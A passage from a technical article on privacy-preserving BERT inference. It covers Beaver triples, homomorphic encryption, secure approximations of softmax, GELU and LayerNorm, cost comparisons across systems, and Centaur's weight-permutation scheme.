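The 12 layers require 90 MiB of traffic in total, not counting the triples. The developer and server can exchange the messages for all the heads in a layer at the same time, so each layer takes two rounds and the whole model takes 24. Centaur also uses Beaver's method to permute the shared scores before the server reconstructs them, which adds to the traffic.

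Using one triple for the whole matrix product greatly reduces how many masked numbers the companies have to open. Computing the scores of one head takes $128 \times 64 \times 128$, or about a million, multiplications of single numbers. With a separate triple for each multiplication, the companies would have to open about 2.1 million masked numbers. With a matrix triple they open 16,384, because each entry of $Q$ is masked only once even though it is used in 128 multiplications.

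Longer prompts cost disproportionately more. With $n$ tokens, width $d$ and $H$ heads, the traffic per layer is:

$$384\,nd + 128\,Hn^2 \text{ bits}$$

The $n^2$ term comes entirely from masking $P$, which has a row and a column for every token. At 512 tokens, the longest prompt BERT accepts, a layer needs 66 MiB of traffic and the whole model needs 792 MiB, almost nine times as much as at 128 tokens.

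### Where the triples come from

*LRD-MPC* (2026) divides the protocol, as is usual, into an offline phase that doesn't depend on the input and an online phase that does. The 90 MiB includes only online traffic. The triples still have to be generated in the offline phase, and a service that is busy all day has to generate them as fast as it uses them.

In Centaur, the client is the dealer. Dealing the triples takes about 300 million multiplications for BERT-base, which an ordinary laptop can handle easily. The triples are large, though, and each company needs 72 MiB of shares for a 128-token prompt.

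Most of these numbers are random, so the client can send each company a short seed to generate them from. Only the server's share of $C$ can't come from a seed, because the two shares of $C$ must add up to $AB$. This share is 27 MiB. A hospital could upload it in a second or two, while a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second would take about 23 seconds per prompt.

An outside dealer would take over this work, but the client would then have to trust another company. The dealer knows $A$, and both the developer and the server know $E$. If the dealer colludes with either of them, they can add $A$ and $E$ to get $X$.

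The same problem arises if one of the computing parties deals the triples. In a presentation on BumbleBee, Lu and colleagues sort six systems by the source of their random material. They list SIGMA under "trusted third party", MPCFormer and SHAFT under "trusted first party", and Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee as systems in which the two parties generate the material themselves. A first party that knows $A$ can read every activation that the companies mask with $A$ and open. This arrangement is fine for measuring speed but does not protect the prompt from that party.

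The developer and the server can also make triples without a dealer. Each draws its own random shares of $A$ and $B$. They also need shares of $C$, which contains the cross terms $A_0B_1$ and $A_1B_0$. Computing shares of these cross terms is the original problem again, but the matrices are now random, so the two parties can do the slow work before any prompt arrives.

The two parties can do this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a party compute on encrypted numbers without the key. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* describes it as the typical source of triples for two servers. For the first cross term, the developer encrypts $A_0$ and sends it to the server. The server multiplies the encrypted matrix by $B_1$, subtracts a random matrix $R$ and sends the result back. The developer decrypts it to get $A_0B_1 - R$, and the server keeps $R$, so they hold shares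 of $A_0B_1$. They do the same for the other cross term. In the Nimbus paper, Li and colleagues describe these steps for multiplying a shared activation by the server's weights.

BumbleBee applies homomorphic encryption directly to the shares of the activations instead of using the triple. It computes one encrypted product for each cross term, so encryption becomes part of the online phase. Lu and colleagues found that older methods of this kind wasted most of their traffic because each encrypted message contained a long vector with only a few entries that belonged to the result. Multiplying a 16 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 3072 matrix required about 25 MB of messages. An existing method of packing the useful entries together reduced this to 2.9 MB but was very slow. Their own method takes about 1.6% of the packing time, with traffic of the same order.

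Their software multiplies a 128 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 768 matrix in less than a second. The cross terms for one layer's triples involve about two-thirds as many multiplications. If the time is proportional to the number of multiplications, BERT-base's 12 layers would need no more than about eight seconds of preparation per prompt. *CryptGNN* calls it impractical to use homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer to make a new triple for every request. This seems too pessimistic about homomorphic encryption for a model as small as BERT-base, although eight seconds is a long time for a busy chatbot.

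Oblivious transfer is a protocol in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver gets one of them. The sender doesn't learn which one the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. Two parties can use it to multiply two numbers by going through one of them bit by bit.

Suppose the two parties work modulo 10, the developer has 3, and the server has 2, which is 10 in binary. For the last bit, the developer draws a random 7 and offers either 7 or 7 + 3, which wraps around to 0. The server's bit is 0, so it takes the 7. For the next bit, the developer draws a random 4 and offers either 4 or 4 + 6, which wraps around to 0. The developer adds 6 instead of 3 because this bit is worth twice as much. The server's bit is 1, so it takes the 0. The server's share is 7 + 0 = 7. The developer's share is −(7 + 4), which is 9 modulo 10. Their sum is 16, or 6 modulo 10,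 which is 3 × 2.

This requires little computation but a lot of traffic. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes 64 transfers, which come to about 260 bytes even if the sender leaves out the bits that would wrap around. The two attention products in BERT-base have about 604 million multiplications in their cross terms, so the preparation would need roughly 157 GB of traffic. Homomorphic encryption is the better choice for matrices of this size.

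### The linear-layer algorithms of 2026

Yang, Liu and Yao (2026) combine the two ideas in *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference*. In their method, the client and server do all the homomorphic encryption before the prompt arrives and exchange only masked shares afterwards. They use the older setting, in which the server owns the model.

For a product with the server's weights $W$, the client draws a random mask $U$ and uses the identity:

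$$XW = UW + (X - U)W$$

Before the prompt arrives, the client encrypts $U$ and sends it to the server. The server multiplies it by $W$, subtracts its own random matrix $R$ and returns the result, which the client decrypts and keeps as its share of $XW$. When the prompt arrives, the client sends its share of $X$, minus $U$. The server adds its own share of $X$ to get $X - U$, multiplies by $W$ and adds $R$.

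For the scores, the algorithm masks the layer's input $X$ and not $Q$ and $K$. Let $G = W_QW_K^\top$ for one head, and let $D = X - U$. Then:

$$QK^\top = XGX^\top = UGU^\top + UGD^\top + DGU^\top + DGD^\top$$

The first term doesn't depend on the prompt, so the client and the server can prepare it in advance under encryption. The server knows both $D$ and $G$, so it computes the last term itself. The two parties compute the middle terms with masked copies of $UG$ and $GU^\top$ that they also prepared in advance. They exchange masked shares of $X$ only once for all heads.

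Yang and colleagues say that Beaver triples require two rounds and traffic proportional to $n^2$ for the two attention products, while their own algorithms require one round and traffic proportional to $n$. This claim doesn't hold for the two products together.

With Beaver's method, the traffic for $QK^\top$ is already proportional to $n$, and only $PV$ has an $n^2$ term. Their algorithm for $PV$ also exchanges masked shares of the $n \times n$ matrix $P$, so its traffic grows with $n^2$. It needs a second exchange because $P$ doesn't exist until after softmax.

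The client also sends an $n \times d$ correction matrix for every head. At 64 bits per entry, the dimensions in their algorithms give 1.5 MiB per layer for the scores, compared with Beaver's 3 MiB, and 12 MiB for $PV$, compared with Beaver's 4.5 MiB. The total is 13.5 MiB per layer, compared with Beaver's 7.5 MiB.

The new algorithms improve mainly on systems that use homomorphic encryption online, while the client waits. The slowest step in these systems is usually key switching, which returns a ciphertext to the original key after a multiplication or a rotation. BLB, a 2025 system that alternates between encryption and shares, needs 666 key switches per attention head for the projections and the two products, while the new algorithms need none online. These are operation counts, not measured times, and the new algorithms move most of the encrypted work to the preparation phase.

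Their security proof also has a gap. Like the proof for Beaver's method, it uses a simulator and requires masks that are uniform over the whole range, but their way of handling wraparound limits each mask to one-eighth of the range. An activation therefore shifts the distribution of its masked value slightly, as it does with floating-point shares. In a 64-bit range with 16 fractional bits, a value of 4 shifts the distribution by about one part in nine trillion, so the leak is negligible. The leak would matter for activations close to the largest values the algorithm allows.

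These algorithms change little for Centaur, because the developer and the server already multiply by the permuted weights without exchanging messages. *LRD-MPC* makes linear layers more efficient by replacing large matrices with products of thinner ones, but this would not reduce Centaur's traffic for its weights either. The developer and the server could still borrow the idea of masking $X$ once for all the heads, but the prepared material would then have to include $UGU^\top$. The client could not deal this product because it depends on the weights, which the client must not see.

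## Softmax, GELU and LayerNorm computed on shares

With multiplication triples, the developer and the server can compute every matrix product in a layer, but applying softmax, GELU or LayerNorm to each share separately gives the wrong answer. Suppose a score is 5, the developer's share is 3 and the server's share is 2. The exponentials of the shares are 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 27.5, but $e^5$ is 148.4.

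If the shares of 5 are 3 and 2, multiplying their exponentials gives the right answer, since $e^3 \cdot e^2 = e^{3+2}$. But the sum of real shares can wrap around. Modulo 256, the shares of 5 could be 201 and 60, and their exponentials multiply to $e^{261}$, which is too large by a factor of $e^{256}$. Lu and colleagues mention an earlier protocol for exponentials that needs either a range of about 128 bits or inputs between −5 and 5 to keep failures rare.

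Two parties can add, multiply and compare secret-shared numbers without revealing them. These operations are enough to approximate softmax, GELU and LayerNorm as closely as a transformer needs. Neither party therefore has to see the activations, and designers who choose to reconstruct them do so for speed.

### Comparing two shared numbers

To find out which of two scores is larger, the companies subtract their shares and look for the sign of the difference. Negative numbers fill the upper half of the range, so the sign is the top bit. The top bit of a sum depends on the top bits of the two shares and on whether the lower bits produce a carry:

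$$\text{sign}(x) = \text{top}(x_0) \oplus \text{top}(x_1) \oplus \text{carry}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means exclusive or, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1.

The earlier shares 201 and 60, modulo 256, have top bits 1 and 0 and remainders 73 and 60. The remainders add up to 133, which is at least 128, so there is a carry. The sign bit is $1 \oplus 0 \oplus 1 = 0$, which is correct because the secret, 5, is not negative. If the server holds 50 instead of 60, the remainders add up to only 123, so there is no carry. The sign bit is then 1, and the secret is −5.

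Each company can read the top bit of its own share, so the two need to exchange messages only to compute the carry. They compute it from the individual bits of their shares, using oblivious transfer or multiplications of shared bits. In SHAFT, a comparison of 64-bit numbers takes 8 rounds. The companies end up with shares of the answer, so neither knows which score was larger.

They can still use the answer $c$, which is 1 when $a > b$ and 0 otherwise, to compute the larger number as $b + c(a - b)$. This takes one multiplication.

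### Softmax step by step

Subtracting the same number from every score in a row does not change the softmax result. The companies subtract the largest score, which keeps every exponential between 0 and 1 and the sum of a row between 1 and the number of tokens. Without this step, a single score of 33 would overflow the fixed-point range.

The companies find the largest of the 128 scores in a row by comparing them in pairs, keeping the larger score from each pair, and repeating until one remains after seven levels. This takes 127 comparisons per row, or about 2.3 million for all of BERT-base. They can process the rows in parallel but must complete the levels in sequence. Kei and Chow count 116 rounds for CrypTen's softmax on 128 scores. The exponential takes 8 rounds and the division takes 28, which leaves 80 for the maximum.

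For the exponential, BumbleBee uses an approximation that needs only squaring:

$$e^x \approx \begin{cases} \left(1 + \dfrac{x}{2^n}\right)^{2^n} & \text{if } T \leq x \leq 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } x < T \end{cases}$$

Lu and colleagues set $n = 6$, so the companies divide $x$ by 64, add 1 and square the result six times. For $x = -2$, they start from 0.96875 and get 0.938, 0.881, 0.776, 0.602, 0.362 and finally 0.131, compared with the true value of 0.135. The error is largest near −2, and Lu and colleagues report an average error within $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001.

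The cut-off $T$ comes from the precision of the numbers. BumbleBee uses 18 fractional bits, and $e^{-13}$ is smaller than $2^{-18}$, so the exponential of anything below −13 would round to about zero. The experiments used −14. The cut-off also prevents a serious error. Without it, the formula for $x = -128$ would start from $1 - 2 = -1$, and squaring that gives 1, so the least relevant token in the row would get as much weight as the most relevant one.

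CrypTen, the usual older baseline, uses the same formula with eight squarings and no cut-off. To square a shared number, the companies open it under a single mask, so each sends one 64-bit number. An exponential therefore takes 8 rounds and $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ bits of traffic. BERT-base needs about 2.36 million exponentials for a 128-token prompt. Their traffic totals 288 MiB, more than three times that of the two matrix products in attention.

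Adding up the exponentials needs no messages. To divide by the sum $s$, the companies compute $1/s$ with Newton's method, which improves a guess $y$ by repeating:

$$y \leftarrow 2y - sy^2$$

Suppose $s$ is 2.5 and the first guess is 0.3. The next values are 0.375, 0.3984 and 0.39999, and the correct answer is 0.4. Each step squares the relative error, so a few steps are enough if the first guess is reasonable. Each step takes two multiplications, one after the other.

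Lu and colleagues found that the standard softmax code in SPU, the library on which they built BumbleBee, divided every entry of a row by the row's sum. Computing one reciprocal per row and multiplying each entry by it is much more efficient. In BERT-base, this replaces about 2.36 million divisions with 18,432. Lu and colleagues blame the extra divisions, more than softmax itself, for the bottleneck in private inference that several papers had attributed to softmax.

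### Softmax without a maximum

SHAFT avoids the maximum, the exponential and the division altogether. It starts by giving all $m$ tokens in a row the same weight, $1/m$, and then adjusts the weights in $t$ small steps:

$$y \leftarrow y + \frac{1}{t}\,(x - \langle x, y\rangle) * y$$

Here $x$ is the row of scores, $y$ is the row of weights, $\langle x, y\rangle$ is the weighted average score, and $*$ multiplies entry by entry. At each step, tokens with above-average scores gain weight and the others lose it. For a row with scores 2 and 0 and $t = 16$, the weight of the first token rises from 0.5 to 0.531 after one step, 0.562 after two, and 0.887 after 16, compared with 0.881 under softmax.

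The method is reliable only if the largest and smallest scores differ by no more than $t$, so Kei and Chow limit the scores to between −4 and 12 and take 16 steps. Limiting the scores takes 9 rounds and the steps take 32, for a total of 41 rounds regardless of row length. CrypTen takes 116 rounds for a row of 128 scores. In Kei and Chow's test, a row of 128 took 0.14 seconds instead of 0.37, with 1.3 times the traffic.

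The limits distort unusual rows. Scores of 12 and 20 would both count as 12, so the two tokens would get equal weight, although softmax would give nearly all of it to the second. In a decoder, the companies also have to leave out the masked positions beforehand, because the lower limit would turn their scores of minus infinity into −4. This is easy because everyone knows which positions the mask covers.

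### GELU and LayerNorm

GELU is nearly zero for very negative inputs and nearly equal to its input for large positive ones. Only the middle needs a real approximation. BumbleBee divides the number line into four pieces:

| Input | Approximation of GELU |
|---|---|
| Below −5 | −0.00001 |
| −5 to −1.97 | polynomial of degree 3 |
| −1.97 to 3 | polynomial of degree 6 |
| Above 3 | $x - 0.00001$ |

The companies must not learn which piece an activation falls in, so they evaluate both polynomials every time and use the shared answers to three comparisons to select the right result. Lu and colleagues chose polynomials that nearly agree around −1.97, so a slightly wrong comparison does no harm there and the companies can ignore the last few bits when they compare. Running the three comparisons as one batch cut the computing time for GELU by about 35%.

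BOLT uses the symmetry of GELU so that it needs only one polynomial, of degree 4 in $|x|$. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps several polynomial pieces but selects the coefficients before evaluation, so the two parties evaluate only one polynomial.

SHAFT replaces the polynomials with a sum of eight sine waves, which are much easier to compute on shares than exponentials. The companies open $x - r$ for a random $r$, then use the addition formula and shares of $\sin r$ and $\cos r$ that they already hold to get shares of $\sin x$ in one round. Wraparound doesn't affect the result because the period of the waves divides the range evenly. Kei and Chow report a maximum error of 0.0046 for their GELU approximation, compared with 0.0094 for BOLT's.

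For LayerNorm, the mean is free and the variance needs one squaring. The companies then need $1/\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is the variance, and another version of Newton's method provides it:

$$y \leftarrow \frac{y\,(3 - vy^2)}{2}$$

To compute the inverse square root in LayerNorm, SHAFT uses 8 communication rounds for an exponential that supplies the first guess and 10 more for five steps that refine it. Each LayerNorm needs only one inverse square root per token, so the traffic is small, but LayerNorm still accounts for 43–45% of all the rounds in SHAFT, more than softmax.

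### Close approximations or retraining

The systems differ in how closely they follow the original functions and in who has to take part.

| System | Who takes part | Softmax | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT, BumbleBee | client and model owner | maximum, exponential, division | no |
| PUMA | three computing parties | maximum, exponential, division | no |
| SHAFT | two servers and a dealer | 16 small steps | no |
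| MPCFormer, SecFormer | two parties and a dealer | quadratic | yes |
| EncFormer | client and model owner | fifth power | yes |
| SIGMA, FuseFSS | two servers and a dealer | maximum, then prepared keys | no |

Close approximations work with an existing model and barely change its answers. When Lu and colleagues ran BERT-base on three language tasks with BumbleBee, accuracy stayed at 70.0% on one and fell from 90.3% to 90.2% on another. On the third, scored by correlation, the result fell from 0.616 to 0.608. Kei and Chow found losses of less than half a percentage point on their two accuracy tasks. However, close approximations require a lot of data traffic. By Kei and Chow's figures, one layer of BERT-base needs about 366 MB for softmax and 354 MB for GELU, together more than 90 times the traffic of the two attention products.

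MPCFormer saves much of this work by replacing softmax with a different function:

$$\frac{(x_i + c)^2}{\sum_j (x_j + c)^2}$$

This still needs a division but no maximum or exponential. However, it approximates softmax poorly. With $c = 5$, the scores 4, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.57, 0.25 and 0.18, while softmax gives them 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A score of −9 gets as much weight as a score of −1. The developer therefore has to retrain the model, usually by distillation, which trains the altered model to imitate the original. Distillation is meant to recover the accuracy lost to such rough replacements, which Kei and Chow put at more than five percentage points.

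SecFormer also replaces softmax with a quadratic, but keeps a close approximation of GELU. Kei and Chow warn that SecFormer's experiments relied on a truncation protocol in CrypTen that other researchers have since found to be insecure.

For softmax, *EncFormer* adds a constant to each score, raises the result to the fifth power, and divides by a fixed number, so the weights in a row no longer have to add up to one. In LayerNorm, it divides by another fixed number instead of the standard deviation, which makes the whole step linear, so it requires no messages between the parties. The nonlinear steps in a layer need only 7 rounds, 3 for softmax and 4 for GELU.

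After retraining, the model's accuracy was 91.8% on a sentiment task, compared with 92.4% for the standard model, and 70.0% on a harder reasoning task, compared with 72.6%. The developer has to repeat the retraining with suitable data for every task, which may be acceptable for a hospital's classifier but is a serious obstacle for a general chatbot.

Retraining doesn't guarantee a faster system. Lu and colleagues ran MPCFormer, which relies on retraining, and PUMA, which keeps the functions almost unchanged, on the same machines with BERT-base, 128 tokens and a 1-gigabit network. MPCFormer took 2.8 minutes and used 12.1 GB of communication, while PUMA took 2.2 minutes and used 10.8 GB. But PUMA needs a third computing party that doesn't collude with the other two.

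### Function secret sharing

SIGMA and FuseFSS move most of the work on nonlinear steps to a dealer, who does it before the prompt arrives. A small example modulo 10 shows the principle. Suppose the companies want to know whether a shared digit $x$ is at least 5. The dealer picks a random mask, say 7, and writes down the answers for all ten digits, shifted by seven places:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
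|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dealer splits every entry into two random shares and gives each company one list of shares, along with a share of the mask. If $x$ is 4 and the mask is 7, the companies open $4 + 7$, which is 1 modulo 10. This masked opening reveals nothing about $x$. Each company then looks up position 1 in its own list, and the two entries are shares of 0, the correct answer.

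A list for 64-bit numbers would need $2^{64}$ entries. Function secret sharing replaces it with two short keys, one for each company, which the companies use to calculate their shares of the entry at any position. For a comparison, the length of a key grows with the number of bits rather than the number of positions. The keys, like most shares in practice, depend on a pseudorandom generator.

SIGMA uses a separate hand-designed protocol for each function. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a compiler that turns every function into the same two operations. The first makes all the comparisons the function needs, and the second looks up the polynomial coefficients for the interval containing $x$. The companies receive both results as shares and evaluate a single polynomial with multiplication triples.

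The mask shifts the boundaries between the pieces, and a piece that crosses the end of the range splits in two. If the keys were longer whenever this happened, their length would reveal something about the mask, and therefore about $x$. The FuseFSS compiler prevents this by padding all the keys for a function to the same shape. In a test of GELU, the padding raised the time for one evaluation from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

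This method works on one number at a time, so the companies still need a tournament to find the maximum of a row. In BERT-base, the tournament takes 77 of the 160 milliseconds that FuseFSS spends on softmax.

The main drawback of function secret sharing is the size of its keys, which the companies can use only once. A 128-token prompt in BERT-base needs 18.1 GB of keys with SIGMA and 13.7 GB with FuseFSS. Delivering 13.7 GB at 1 gigabit per second takes almost two minutes. The keys are about 500 times as large as the material a client uploads in Centaur for the attention products, so in practice function secret sharing needs a separate dealer with a fast connection.

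### End-to-end times

The published times are hard to compare because they were measured at different network speeds. Kei and Chow say they used the same network settings as BumbleBee and were 5.3 times as fast on BERT-base. But Lu and colleagues tested BumbleBee at 1 gigabit per second, and Kei and Chow's times fit only 1 gigabyte per second, which is eight times as fast. Ma and colleagues also used gigabytes per second.

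The table gives times for the four most recent systems on the slower networks, running BERT-base with 128 tokens. The times for SHAFT and FuseFSS are converted using the formula in both papers, which counts the traffic once for each company.

| System | 1 gigabit per second | 400 megabits per second | Reported traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee | 153 s | 292 s | 6.4 GB |
| EncFormer | 126 s | 174 s | 2.2 GB |
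| SHAFT | about 175 s (published: 28.6 s at 1 gigabyte) | about 430 s (published: 66.5 s at 400 megabytes) | 10.5 GB |
| FuseFSS | about 16 s (published: 3.4 s at 1 gigabyte) | about 41 s (published: 9.9 s at 400 megabytes) | 0.9 GB, plus 13.7 GB of keys |

Round-trip delay is 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds in the faster setting and 4 milliseconds in the slower one. On BumbleBee's own network, SHAFT loses its advantage. If the link can carry full traffic in both directions at once, SHAFT would need about 91 seconds, still far short of a fivefold improvement. BumbleBee also ran on CPUs, while the other three used GPUs.

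EncFormer's lead over BumbleBee is smaller than the EncFormer paper suggests. The paper lists BumbleBee at 4.3 minutes for BERT-base, but Lu and colleagues measured 2.55 minutes, and EncFormer takes 2.1 minutes. For GPT-2 with 64 tokens, EncFormer is slightly slower, at 1.6 minutes against the 1.5 minutes Lu and colleagues report for BumbleBee. The 2.2 GB in the table also leaves out the traffic for switching between encryption and shares, which adds about a tenth.

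FuseFSS is by far the fastest once the keys are in place. If the wait for the keys is included, its total time at 1 gigabit per second is about the same as EncFormer's. Ma and colleagues also treat the model's weights as public by default, so their times are for a system that protects only the prompt. Hiding the weights would make the linear layers slower.

Larger models show the same trade-off. BumbleBee needs 8 minutes and 6.3 GB to generate one token with LLaMA-7B from an 8-token prompt. FuseFSS runs the same model on 64 tokens in 8.9 seconds between two graphics processors, but uses 134 GB of keys.

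All of these systems are far slower than ordinary inference. *EncFormer* reports 4.5 milliseconds for unprotected BERT-base inference on a single A100 GPU, and its own protocol is about 28,000 times slower.

The time that reconstruction could save depends on the system. It would help a lot in SHAFT, where softmax and GELU account for most of the traffic. In FuseFSS, softmax, GELU and LayerNorm take 0.28 of the 1.15 seconds that the two graphics processors spend on a BERT-base prompt, so reconstruction would save at most a quarter of the time. It would also make most of the keys unnecessary.

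## Reconstructing permuted activations at the server

Centaur handles softmax, GELU and LayerNorm without comparisons, polynomials or function keys. For each operation, the developer sends its share to the server. The server adds the two shares, applies the ordinary function and sends the developer a new share of the result. The server obtains the real activations, but the developer has secretly shuffled their order. Luo and colleagues presented Centaur at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025.

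The shuffling uses a permutation matrix, which is a square matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. If $X$ has 768 columns and $\pi$ is a 768 × 768 permutation matrix, then $X\pi$ has the same columns in a different order. Multiplying $X\pi$ by $\pi^\top$ restores the original order, because $\pi\pi^\top$ is the identity matrix.

### Permuting the weights

Before any prompt arrives, the developer draws two permutation matrices, $\pi$ and $\pi_f$. In BERT-base, $\pi$ reorders the 768 entries of a hidden state, which is the vector that represents one token at a given layer. $\pi_f$ reorders the 3,072 entries inside the feed-forward network. The developer applies both matrices to the weights and sends the permuted weights to the server.

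| Weights | Size in BERT-base | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table $W_E$ | 30,522 × 768 | $W_E\pi$ |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | 768 × 64 each, per head | $\pi^\top W_Q$, $\pi^\top W_K$, $\pi^\top W_V$ |
| Output projection $W_O$ | 768 × 768 | $W_O\pi$ |
| First feed-forward matrix $W_1$ | 768 × 3072 | $\pi^\top W_1\pi_f$ |
| Second feed-forward matrix $W_2$ | 3072 × 768 | $\pi_f^\top W_2\pi$ |
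| LayerNorm vectors $\gamma$, $\beta$ | 768 each | $\gamma\pi$, $\beta\pi$ |

Multiplying a weight matrix by $\pi^\top$ on the left cancels the permutation of its input, and multiplying it by $\pi$ on the right permutes its output. The biases of the last three matrices get the same permutation as the outputs they are added to.

The dimensions of these forms match. Luo and colleagues mix two conventions for writing weight matrices, and in one list they multiply $W_1$ by the permutation for the attention scores. That permutation has one row per token, so its dimensions don't match those of $W_1$.

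Every layer has to use the same $\pi$ because each layer adds its input to its output, and both must be in the same order. This order stays the same across prompts until the developer permutes the weights again and uploads a new copy.

The developer also gives $\pi$ to the client, so that the client can put the answer back in order. This works only if the answer has 768 entries. GPT-2 returns a score for each of 50,257 tokens, so it would need a permutation of that size. With BERT, the last step of Luo and colleagues' algorithm produces shares of the answer in its normal order, so the client only has to add them.

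### From the prompt to the attention scores

The client writes its prompt as a matrix $T$, with a row for each token and a column for each of the 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of its token and zeros elsewhere. The client splits $T$ into two shares and sends one to each company. At 64 bits per entry, a share of a 128-token prompt takes up 30 MiB, though one company can generate its share from a seed.

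Both companies have $W_E\pi$, so each can look up the tokens on its own share:

$$T_0(W_E\pi) + T_1(W_E\pi) = TW_E\pi$$

BERT then adds a vector for each position, which the developer can do on its own share, and applies a LayerNorm. The companies now hold shares of $X\pi$, where $X$ is the input to the first layer. To get the queries, each multiplies its share by the permuted weights:

$$(X\pi)_0(\pi^\top W_Q) + (X\pi)_1(\pi^\top W_Q) = X\pi\pi^\top W_Q = XW_Q = Q$$

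For example, suppose a token's vector is $(1, 2, 0)$ and the permutation moves the last entry to the front, giving $(0, 1, 2)$. The rows of the weight matrix move in the same way, so the product is unchanged:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

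The companies compute shares of $K$ and $V$ in the same way. They don't need to exchange messages for any of this. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are all in their normal order, but each company has only a share of each matrix.

BERT also adds biases to the queries, keys and values. The developer can't send the biases to the server, because no permutation hides them. Luo and colleagues have the developer split them into shares, but it would be simpler for the developer to add them to its own share.

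The companies then compute $QK^\top$ with a multiplication triple, divide by 8 and add the mask. This gives them shares of the score matrix $S$. The server can't safely reconstruct $S$ yet, because nothing has shuffled it. Permuting the columns of $Q$ and $K$ beforehand would not help. If the developer reordered the 64 columns of both with a permutation $\sigma$, it would cancel:

$$(Q\sigma)(K\sigma)^\top = Q\sigma\sigma^\top K^\top = QK^\top$$

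Each score is a sum over 64 features, so the order of the features doesn't affect it. The rows and columns of $S$ stand for tokens, so only a permutation of tokens can shuffle them.

### Shuffling the scores

Centaur therefore uses another permutation matrix, $\pi_s$, of size $n \times n$. The companies hold shares of it and compute $S\pi_s$ with another triple. This reorders the columns of $S$ but not its rows.

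After softmax, the companies hold shares of $P\pi_s$, where $P$ is the matrix of attention weights. The rows of $V$ have to be in the same order, so the companies also compute $\pi_s^\top V$. The permutation then cancels in the last product:

$$(P\pi_s)(\pi_s^\top V) = PV$$

Shuffling the scores adds two shared products per head. The companies could restore the order of $P$ instead of shuffling $V$, but $P$ has 128 columns, while $V$ has only 64.

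Luo and colleagues say in their overview and security analysis that the developer draws $\pi_s$ along with the other permutations during setup, but in their algorithm for the shuffling step, the client draws it and sends a share to each company.

The algorithm makes more sense because the size of $\pi_s$ depends on the prompt's length, which the developer doesn't know during setup. A permutation from the setup phase would also stay the same for many prompts, so the server could find it once and reuse it. The client knows the length and already deals the triples, so it can send shares of a new $\pi_s$ with them.

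### Adding the shares and applying the function

Let $Z$ be the input to a nonlinear step, and let $\pi$ stand for whichever permutation applies. The companies take three steps:

1. The developer sends its share of $Z\pi$ to the server.
2. The server adds its own share to get $Z\pi$ and computes $f(Z\pi)$ in the clear.
3. The server draws a random matrix $R$ and sends it to the developer as the developer's new share. It keeps $f(Z\pi) - R$ as its own.

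Like any fresh share, $R$ reveals nothing to the developer. The server could send a short seed instead of $R$, which would halve the traffic for the step.

The result is correct only if the function gives the same values whether the permutation is applied before or after it, so that $f(Z\pi) = f(Z)\pi$. This holds for GELU because it acts on each number separately. The hyperbolic tangent in BERT's classifier also acts on each number separately, and the companies handle it in the same way.

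Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so reordering the scores reorders the weights without changing their values. For example, the scores $(2, 0, 1)$ give the weights $(0.67, 0.09, 0.24)$. Moving the last score to the front gives $(1, 2, 0)$, with weights $(0.24, 0.67, 0.09)$.

LayerNorm uses the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a token's vector $x$, and neither depends on the order of the entries. But $\gamma$ and $\beta$ hold a separate number for each entry, so the server needs them in the same order as the vector:

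$$\gamma\pi * \frac{x\pi - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta\pi = \left(\gamma * \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta\right)\pi$$

Here $*$ multiplies entry by entry. This is why the developer sends $\gamma\pi$ and $\beta\pi$.

Yuan and colleagues worked out the same rules for newer models. RMSNorm, the version of LayerNorm in Meta's LLaMA models, works the same way. LLaMA's feed-forward network multiplies the outputs of two weight matrices entry by entry, so both outputs must be in the same order. Yuan and colleagues' printed formula leaves the permutation off one of the two matrices, so it would multiply the wrong entries together. Convolutional and recurrent layers don't fit the scheme.

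### What each party sees

The table shows one 128-token BERT-base prompt passing through the embedding, one layer and the classifier. "Share" includes the masked values that both companies open when they use a triple.

| Step | Size | Developer sees | Server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt $T$ | 128 × 30,522 | share | share |
| Embedding lookup | 128 × 768 | share | share |
| First LayerNorm | 128 × 768 | share | token vectors, columns in order $\pi$ |
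| $Q$, $K$, $V$ | 128 × 64 each, per head | share | share |
| $QK^\top$ and shuffling | 128 × 128 per head | share | share |
| Softmax | 128 × 128 per head | share | scores and attention weights, columns in order $\pi_s$ |
| $PV$ | 128 × 64 per head | share | share |
| $W_O$, adding the input back | 128 × 768 | share | share |
| LayerNorm | 128 × 768 | share | hidden states, columns in order $\pi$ |
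| First feed-forward matrix | 128 × 3072 | share | share |
| GELU | 128 × 3072 | share | feed-forward activations, columns in order $\pi_f$ |
| Second feed-forward matrix, adding the input back | 128 × 768 | share | share |
| LayerNorm | 128 × 768 | share | hidden states, columns in order $\pi$ |
| Tanh before the classifier | 1 × 768 | share | one vector, in order $\pi$ |
| Answer | one number per class | share | share |

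The client sees its prompt, the answer, $\pi$, $\pi_s$ and the random matrices it deals. The server reconstructs about 9.5 million numbers over all 12 layers.

The server can also work out values that the table lists as shares. After the first LayerNorm it knows $X\pi$ in full, and the developer has already given it $\pi^\top W_Q$ and $\pi^\top W_K$. The server can multiply them without breaking the protocol:

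$$(X\pi)(\pi^\top W_Q) = Q, \qquad (X\pi)(\pi^\top W_K) = K$$

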